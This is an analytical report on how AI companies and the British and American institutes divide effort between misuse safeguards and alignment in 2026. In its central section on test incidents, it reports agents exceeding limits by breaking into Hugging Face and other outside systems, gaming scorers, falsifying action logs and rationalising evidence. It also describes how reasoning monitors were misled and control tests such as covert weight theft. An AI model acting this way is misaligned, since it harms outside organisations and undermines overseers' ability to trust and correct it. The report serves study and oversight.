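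Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse. The jobs covered nuclear weapons, chemicals and explosives, but also financial scams, so not all of them were about catastrophes. Without a count of alignment openings from the same month, we can't tell from this number which kind of work Anthropic favoured.

A company motivated only by commercial pressure would still spend too little on preventing a pandemic, even if it understood the risk, because it can't lose more than everything it owns and a pandemic could do far more damage than that. Advertising a job also doesn't guarantee a good hire. Orr described telling useful requests from dangerous ones as a hard technical problem, and an unusually good engineer might solve parts of it that the next candidate couldn't.

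Unreliable agents lose customers too, so the argument for leaving misuse to the market applies to a good part of alignment research as well.

Companies have much less commercial incentive to fix misalignment that customers can't see. A model that hid its aims and did excellent work would sell well until it caused harm. Research on detecting such a model has little immediate commercial value, so it is probably more neglected than work on misuse classifiers or ordinary reliability.

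Customers can also oppose safeguards. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models gave less effective help with requests related to developing frontier language models, without telling the user. After what Willison called "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Such requests would now go openly to the weaker Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI research entirely.

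In 2023, Greenblatt listed large-scale unauthorised AI research among the main dangers of misuse, because governments might one day need to pause AI development. Few customers worry about such research, and some do AI research themselves. Commercial incentives therefore seem to work best at preventing the kinds of misuse that customers and the public already fear.

### Whether alignment progress can be measured

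Another argument for safeguards work is that its results are easier to measure. This is true of many classifiers, but some alignment research now produces clear numbers too.

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So once someone has defined a failure well enough to score it, people and AI systems can compare and improve methods for reducing it, much as they do with jailbreak defences.

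The main uncertainty is whether such results apply to the models that matter most. Orr, commenting on other alignment research, warned that many findings from small models fail to generalise to large ones. Jailbreak researchers face this problem less because they can test the actual product.

It is also much harder to tell which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE*, also published in August 2026, with 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best AI model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, and with so few pairs it would reach 60% about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

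The human agreement rate may matter more for deciding how to divide effort. If people agree with the experts only about three quarters of the time, a company will often unknowingly fund the weaker of two alignment projects. That lowers the expected benefit of each new alignment team, but it is also a reason to try several approaches at once.

Some measurements of both safeguards and alignment are less reliable than they look. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which extra training on texts about evaluation procedures made models refuse more harmful requests in safety tests. This suggests that a model can score better partly because it recognises the test. Refusal rates measure misuse safeguards, so misuse researchers can't assume their results avoid this problem. A classifier separate from the main model should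 be less affected.

Misuse work is probably still easier to measure than alignment work, but by a smaller margin than in 2023. The search for hidden aims in models remains the hardest kind of alignment research to measure, and it also has the weakest commercial support. A company that funded only measurable work would therefore tend to neglect it for both reasons.

### Whether misalignment is urgent, and whether research can solve it

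Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In remarks quoted by Forbes Australia, he worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Someone who shares this view might read "high" as 30% and use that in place of the 10% in the sum. The last row of the table then puts alignment well ahead, and safeguards would win only if transfer were above 73%. But a short deadline could also reduce the share of the risk that research can remove, since an alignment project that needs five years would contribute almost nothing against a danger that arrives in three. Christiano's view supports quick work on the flaws in current training more clearly than it supports alignment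 research in general.

Großmann challenges the other half of the calculation, the chance that alignment research succeeds. Großmann argues that human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so they don't give developers a single fixed target. Even with a clear target, Großmann argues, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and systems that each met their targets could still cause harm together. In one study Großmann cites, teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

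The claim that nobody can guarantee complete alignment rests partly on mathematical proofs. For sufficiently general systems, checking whether a system is aligned over all possible inputs is undecidable, meaning no procedure can always give the right answer. But these proofs concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The alignment team in the calculation needs to remove only 0.5% of the risk, so its work could be useful even without such a guarantee.

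Großmann answers that a very small failure rate can still produce many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that one failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves. This is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, but a weaker reason to stop improving it, because halving the failure rate would still roughly halve the number of failures.

Several of Großmann's arguments also count against misuse safeguards. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mattsson and colleagues showed in a mathematical model that if an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, advice that fully helps the honest ones helps the malicious ones too. In Großmann's example, a small hacking group comes across an unfamiliar computer system. An AI could explain the system, interpret its logs and adapt existing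 code. Each of these is acceptable help on its own, but together they might enable the group to break in.

If Großmann is right, companies shouldn't simply move people from alignment to classifiers. Work by Mattsson and colleagues supports finding out who users are, as Greenblatt's plan would. Großmann would put resources into a third area, helping institutions and societies withstand harm from AI, whatever its cause. For example, AI agents could flood a government office with applications, and the office and the developers would need to be ready to respond together. Much of this work would happen outside AI companies, so a count of their safeguards and alignment staff would leave it out.

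## The 2026 incidents in which test models broke into outside systems

The people who argued over Anthropic's job advertisement mostly treated misuse and misalignment as separate problems. In 2026, while several companies were testing how much their models could help human hackers, the models broke into real organisations' systems that nobody had told them to attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

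In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that apply to customers to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for much of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored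 them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on part of Hugging Face's live system, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. By then, according to KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in to its system on its own, and OpenAI realised only several days later that its tests were responsible.

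OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also gave Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt a total of six days in its offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved but not OpenAI's planned fixes, so their report is good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, while OpenAI's claims about what would have stopped the attack rest on its own tests.

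### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, all in tests with an outside partner, Irregular. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to its September assessment.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system but stopped when it identified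 the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

Anthropic notified the organisations affected and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Anthropic's four incidents do not include one that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

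Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

### How the companies classed the behaviour

OpenAI calls its case "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Wijk and colleagues' findings support the label, because the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, believing it would help the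 other agents cheat.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. But by September, the company judged the behaviour misaligned, citing Claude's recklessness in pursuing the task and its biased reasoning, in which it explained away evidence that its targets were real.

The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission. Its conduct was careless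 but closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the Meta and Anthropic models were accidentally left in an environment that wasn't sealed off. That would be an operational failure, but it doesn't settle whether a well-behaved model would have attacked anyone.

In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents did try to hide things. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries, all small-scale. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. That is less alarming than a model hiding its aims from its developer, but a model could use the same skill to do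 so.

### Why these cases strain the division

ExploitGym is a dangerous capability evaluation, and OpenAI uses the results to design safeguards for its products. Someone counting safety staff would probably classify the people who run it as working on misuse. But in these incidents, the models caused the harm with no malicious user involved.

The test also created some of the danger, because a company that wants to measure what a criminal could get from a model has to remove the safeguards and tell the model to attack something. Anthropic says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this kind of behaviour because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times. A company that does more testing for misuse could therefore increase its risk from misalignment unless it also spends more on containing the tests.

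The defences don't divide neatly either. Anthropic checked whether several existing ones would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Defence | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Automatic check on a coding agent's actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
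| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The misuse classifiers did best, which is fairly strong evidence that misuse work also helps with at least some misalignment. But the classifiers also flag the test instructions, so a company can't leave them on and still measure what the model can do. The models also weren't trying to defeat the classifiers, so AISI's warning about models that deliberately subvert safeguards still stands.

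### What would have prevented the break-ins

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Ordinary security work would have been enough to prevent them. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, and its agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI would have needed several independent barriers. Isolation would not have helped in AISI's test, where internet access was part of the design.

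Developers can also improve test design with little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to tell the model explicitly what it must not touch. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its coding product reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

The evidence for monitoring is also good, though it is retrospective. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff who receive such an alert are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies developed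 these systems further after the break-ins, so success on those incidents is weaker evidence that the systems would catch a new one.

Mythos 5 also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, which probably makes them easier to catch by reading their reasoning.

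Better-behaved models would also have helped. Anthropic had prepared some early training tasks that rewarded Claude for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. It suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. When it retrained a half-finished version of the model with more alignment tasks, that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

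In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in normal testing, because Anthropic used an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. The original search found the three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect some incidents even from a model that rarely misbehaves, and a fall from 82% to about 30% would not make it safe to run a test that isn't sealed off from outside systems.

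Spending more on secure test environments and live monitoring, which protect against hostile people as well as misaligned models, is probably the quickest way to prevent similar break-ins. Alignment matters more when a model needs internet access to be useful, as it did in AISI's test and does in many products.

### Staff, money and computing power since the incidents

No company has published how many staff or how much money it moved in response, or whether any of it came from work on misuse. The best public figure is that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's newest jailbreak classifiers add only about 1%, although the two figures describe different companies and different kinds of work.

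OpenAI hasn't said what share of its computing power the monitoring covers. If the share were half, a figure used here only for illustration, monitoring would add 10% to the company's total computing bill. Before the break-in, OpenAI closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the increase could be large.

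The Hugging Face incident only partly explains OpenAI's new safeguards. The company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it was also worried about the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. Experts told Fortune that the investigation alone used an estimated $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

The pauses also delayed work at OpenAI. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models due for release, and in mid-August many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was reorganising its Preparedness work in the same weeks.

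Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's transfer of product engineers in the spring was not a response to these incidents, because it didn't yet know of any of them.

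### California's suit against OpenAI

State governments also responded. Alabama's attorney general joined other states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI, then announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of putting growth before safety, misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing his investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without details of those cases, it is hard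 to tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support that reply, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

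Bonta's central argument applies whether the attack was misuse or misalignment, because he treats it as the predictable result of how OpenAI ran its tests. If he wins, AI companies will have a stronger financial reason to secure their testing, which customers rarely see. But he also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during testing. If a court banned that altogether, companies would find it much harder to learn how much their models could help a criminal.

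## The British and American government institutes

Governments also test AI models for dangerous abilities. The British and American institutes don't sell products, so their priorities should depend less on customers and more on what officials think is dangerous. Those priorities also depend on politics, and both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names since the start of 2025.

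### AISI's research agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk and three "solutions" teams that work on defences. Three of the six areas are plainly about misuse.

The Cyber Misuse team works with British security agencies to identify the attacks that could do serious harm and the skills a model would need to carry them out. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests. These can miss what a sophisticated attacker could get a model to do, so the team also has cyber and AI experts work with the model directly to find the limit of what it can do and how little human help it needs. The team also planned a study comparing how well less skilled people do on hacking tasks with an AI model and with only the internet.

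Dual-use Science covers models that are good at scientific work and could therefore help someone misuse science. AISI left the details of this work out of the agenda.

The Criminal Misuse team wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. It put many reworded versions of these questions to a range of models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that these tests used single text questions and measured only whether a model complied. The tests don't show whether the answers would have been much use to a criminal.

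The Autonomous Systems team studies how AI systems could escape human control. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to break an outcome, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the abilities it would require. Its self-replication test has 50 tasks. In one, the tested model has to smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it.

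The team also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. For example, a model might behave well until it sees evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test. Other planned tests would measure whether models tend to preserve themselves or undermine controls.

The last two risk areas, Human Influence and Societal Resilience, cover subjects such as manipulation by chatbots and people's overreliance on AI. Neither area fits well under misuse or misalignment.

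Safeguard Analysis, one of the solutions teams, finds the jailbreaks described earlier and looks for ways to prevent them. It also studies how outsiders hijack AI agents with hidden instructions.

The Control team focuses on AI systems that work inside AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code. It built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that imitate the companies' own software. The model playing the attacker gets an ordinary task and a secret one, such as stealing weights or sabotaging safety research.

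The Alignment team expects control to become unreliable as models improve, so it looks for ways to make very capable systems honest. It tries to prove mathematically that if a training process settles on a stable result, the trained system will have a certain property. It then needs experiments to check whether real training settles this way.

Much of this work builds on debate between AI systems, the method described earlier. One unsolved problem is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to find the flaw.

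### Three ways to count AISI's teams

In the agenda, four teams work mainly on misuse and three mainly on misalignment. Later descriptions of AISI's work give different ratios. The table uses the agenda, the research examples AISI listed on its website in June 2026, and the Red Team's structure described in AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruiting notice from September 2026.

| Description | Mainly misuse | Mainly misalignment | Both or neither |
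|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda, May 2025 | 4: Cyber Misuse, Dual-use Science, Criminal Misuse, Safeguard Analysis | 3: Autonomous Systems, Control, Alignment | 4: Societal Resilience, Human Influence, and two teams that improve testing methods |
| Research areas on the website, June 2026 | 2: Cyber Misuse, Safeguards | 3: Alignment, Control, Autonomy | 2: Human Influence, Societal Resilience |
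| Red Team, September 2026 | 1: Misuse | 2: Alignment, Control | 0 |

Someone could use the first row to argue that AISI favours work on preventing misuse, and either of the others to argue the opposite, but none of the rows reflects team size. The whole Red Team has about a dozen people, according to another AISI job advertisement. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so the last row covers roughly a tenth of them.

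The teams also overlap. AISI's definition of Autonomous Systems includes misuse that escalates out of control. One of its teams for improving testing methods builds AI agents for both hacking and autonomy tests. Many of the Red Team's most influential projects involve people from all three of its sub-teams.

AISI's publications suggest that its Red Team has moved towards misalignment. In its list *Updates on AISI's work*, 11 posts from 2025 are labelled as being from the Red Team or the Control team, then listed separately. Five of the 11 were about misaligned models or ways to control them. From January to October 2026 the Red Team published six posts. Five were on those subjects, and the sixth presented the automated jailbreak technique mentioned earlier.

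These numbers are very small and exclude AISI's cyber work, which it posted about regularly in 2026. They probably also understate work on misuse, which is often too sensitive to publish.

### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

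Kyle wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with in other ways. He had also set up the Criminal Misuse team to work directly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

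Towards the end of the letter, Kyle discussed misalignment without using the word. He wrote that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country could not afford to ignore these risks.

The letter seems to put misuse first, since its examples and the new team concern misuse, while misalignment gets one paragraph about the future. But within weeks AISI was recruiting for its Control and Alignment teams as well as for Safeguard Analysis, and later that year it launched a large fund for alignment research. The change of name therefore seems to have done little harm to work on misalignment, and the research it most clearly hurt was on bias.

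The new emphasis could still gradually shift AISI's work towards misuse. Kyle listed the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community among AISI's partners. These organisations have long experience with criminals and weapons, but probably much less with models that hide their aims, so their requests may tend to focus on misuse.

### What the British money pays for

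AISI receives £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers use too. It doesn't publish a budget for each team, so outsiders can't tell how the £66 million is divided between misuse and misalignment.

AISI's Alignment Project is the easiest funding to classify because all of it is for work on misalignment. AISI started this fund for outside researchers in 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 it had grown to £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each.

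The British government provided only part of the £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds among the backers. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so the fund may be a large one-off rather than a regular part of its spending.

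In October 2026 the British government announced a package with £120 million more for AISI, £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory, and money for cyber programmes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a broader figure from the Budget of £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last multi-year Spending Review. The October package and the £500 million may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

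| Sum | Purpose | Misuse or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | AISI's regular funding | Cannot be divided |
| £27 million | Alignment Project | Misalignment, partly with other funders' money |
| £120 million | Extra money for AISI | Cannot be divided |
| £100 million | Biosecurity laboratory | Mostly misuse, if its main purpose is to guard against deliberate attacks |
| £500 million | AI testing, cyber defence and protection of public services | Mostly cannot be divided |

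Misuse gets £100 million of the sums that can be assigned and misalignment gets £27 million, a ratio of nearly four to one. This is weak evidence of the government's priorities because the ratio depends so much on the laboratory. Laboratories are expensive to build and equip, while many alignment researchers need only salaries and computing power. The laboratory might also be useful against natural outbreaks, which are unrelated to AI.

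The ratio also depends heavily on how AISI plans to spend its extra £120 million, which it has not said. If half went to each risk, the totals would be £160 million for misuse and £87 million for misalignment, a ratio of less than two to one.

Cyber defence is also hard to classify, in this case because it protects against both misuse and misalignment. Officials probably had criminals and hostile states in mind when they asked for the money, but a hospital that fixes its software is also safer from an AI agent that attacks it without instructions, as agents did to several organisations in 2026.

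### Why loss of control is harder to study

The AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that research on loss of control is behind research on other risks. Its early 2026 job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, describes risk models for AI agents as "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons.

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could happen. Experts on biological weapons can list what an attacker has to do, including getting the pathogen, growing it and spreading it. Testers can then check whether an AI system makes any step much easier. For loss of control, researchers have to imagine most of the steps, and they disagree about which are plausible. Without a good risk model, they may test the wrong abilities or misjudge a worrying result.

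AISI was setting up a new team to deal with this problem. One possible project would describe in detail how a model that only appears aligned could cause harm while working inside an AI company. The team would then tell AISI's testers which experiments would best show whether this could happen. It would also look for protections that a government could put in place, with help from people in national security.

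This gap is a good reason to spend more on loss of control, because early work in a neglected field can be unusually valuable. But it also makes it harder to decide what to spend on, because AISI has no simple measure of how close a model is to escaping control.

Recruitment may be difficult too. AISI offers researchers £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and even the top of that range is well below the $285,000 minimum Anthropic offers an integrity analyst. Still, AISI has attracted very good technical people, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

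Alignment has support among AISI's senior staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, helped propose the debate method in 2018 and was advising the new risk modelling team. He also has an alignment organisation called Resolution.

### What AISI learned from its cyber tests

AISI's tests for misuse have become an important source of evidence about misalignment. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Even a team that only wanted to know how much a model could help a criminal would have to study the cheating, because cheating can make a model's score a poor measure of its skill.

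A week after that report, on 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They traced it to the test mentioned earlier, in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. Some safety filters were also off so that AISI could see what a criminal might achieve. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

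Ten out of 122 is about 8%, a far higher rate than the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found when it first searched its records. The rates are not directly comparable, because AISI's comes from one challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's covers a very large number of different tests. But AISI's result suggests that such behaviour can be fairly common when a test gives models the means and a reason to attack.

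AISI then did more work on misalignment and containment. It examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the supply chain, meaning software that other people install and trust. It also built a simulation to test for such attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. By October AISI had tightened the security of its own tests and said there was more to do.

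People hired to study misuse can produce some of the best data on misalignment, which a count of teams would not show. Research on misalignment less often helps prevent misuse. For example, AISI's April 2026 study of whether a model would sabotage safety research is of little use to a company trying to stop criminals from using its model.

### Access to the companies

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and they think its access to models before release has been under threat.

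Losing this access would probably harm AISI's work on misalignment more than its work on misuse. AISI could still attack a released product's safeguards much as a criminal would, although it would find the weaknesses later. But a company's control measures mostly protect its internal systems, which outsiders can't reach. AISI's Control Red Team has been attacking monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it could hardly do this without their cooperation.

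Companies have some reason to cooperate, since they get free advice from skilled attackers. But a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse or delay, so the least safe companies could receive the least scrutiny.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's two directors were worried enough about loss of control to write to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter AISI published on 30 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

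Their main reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This is a strong warning from people with unusually good access to the companies' models, though they left a lot of room for doubt. It is also evidence that AISI's concerns have changed since Kyle's letter of February 2025, which treated risks from the models themselves as a future concern. AISI had apparently already secured its extra money by then, so the letter was probably not just a bid for funding.

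Burnham responded the same day with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the first, which concerns misalignment, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. The fourth includes preventing misuse by keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". The other two, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, would help with both problems.

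Burnham's immediate measures at home were mostly about cyberattacks. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered one that seemed to involve AI tools, and he said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

A government can start securing its own computers immediately, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable AI system, so it would be a little unfair to conclude that the government talks about misalignment and acts on misuse. The Prime Minister's Office also said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The standards could lead to more work on control, depending on what companies would have to do to meet them.

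### How the American institute became CAISI

The American institute began with much the same purpose as the British one. The two agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they published the results of joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

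The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST (2025) described the centre as the AI industry's main contact within the government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

The word "demonstrable" favours work on misuse, because a model's hidden aims are much harder to demonstrate than its ability to write a working attack. Under a strict reading, the centre would start working on misalignment only after it had caused visible harm. Misalignment had caused such harm by the summer of 2026, when models had broken into real companies' systems, so even the strict reading now allows some work on misaligned behaviour.

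By the end of September 2026, the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on that change at NASA. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre studies how to control AI systems smarter than people, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

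### What the American centre works on

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams at the centre, two of which work on the dangers named in Lutnick's statement. The Cyber team tests how well models find and exploit software flaws, and the Chem/Bio team tests their chemical and biological abilities. Both teams look mainly at what these abilities mean for national security.

A third team, Agent Security, studies hijacked agents, poisoned training data, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The first three usually involve attacks by people. Reward hacking is the only misalignment problem NIST names in its description of the teams.

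The other three are harder to classify as misuse or misalignment work. Frontier Assessment compares the general abilities of American and foreign models, Applied Systems measures how AI performs in real work, and Partnerships manages agreements with companies and writes guidelines.

So at least two of the six teams work mainly on misuse and none works mainly on misalignment, whereas AISI's 2025 agenda included three misalignment teams. Counting teams is as weak a measure here as it is for AISI, but a difference this large probably reflects different priorities. The American centre also puts some effort into a third aim, competing with China. Trump's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including analysing the global competition in AI and testing models for national security.

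The centre's published evaluations fit this pattern. The centre and AISI tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and NIST has since published an item on another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These evaluations help the government judge both what attackers could do with open models and how far ahead American companies are.

The centre's most relevant 2026 publication on misaligned behaviour seems to be a set of practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. The advice could be useful, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had such incidents that summer. But it covers what a company should do once something goes wrong more than why a model misbehaves or how to train one that doesn't.

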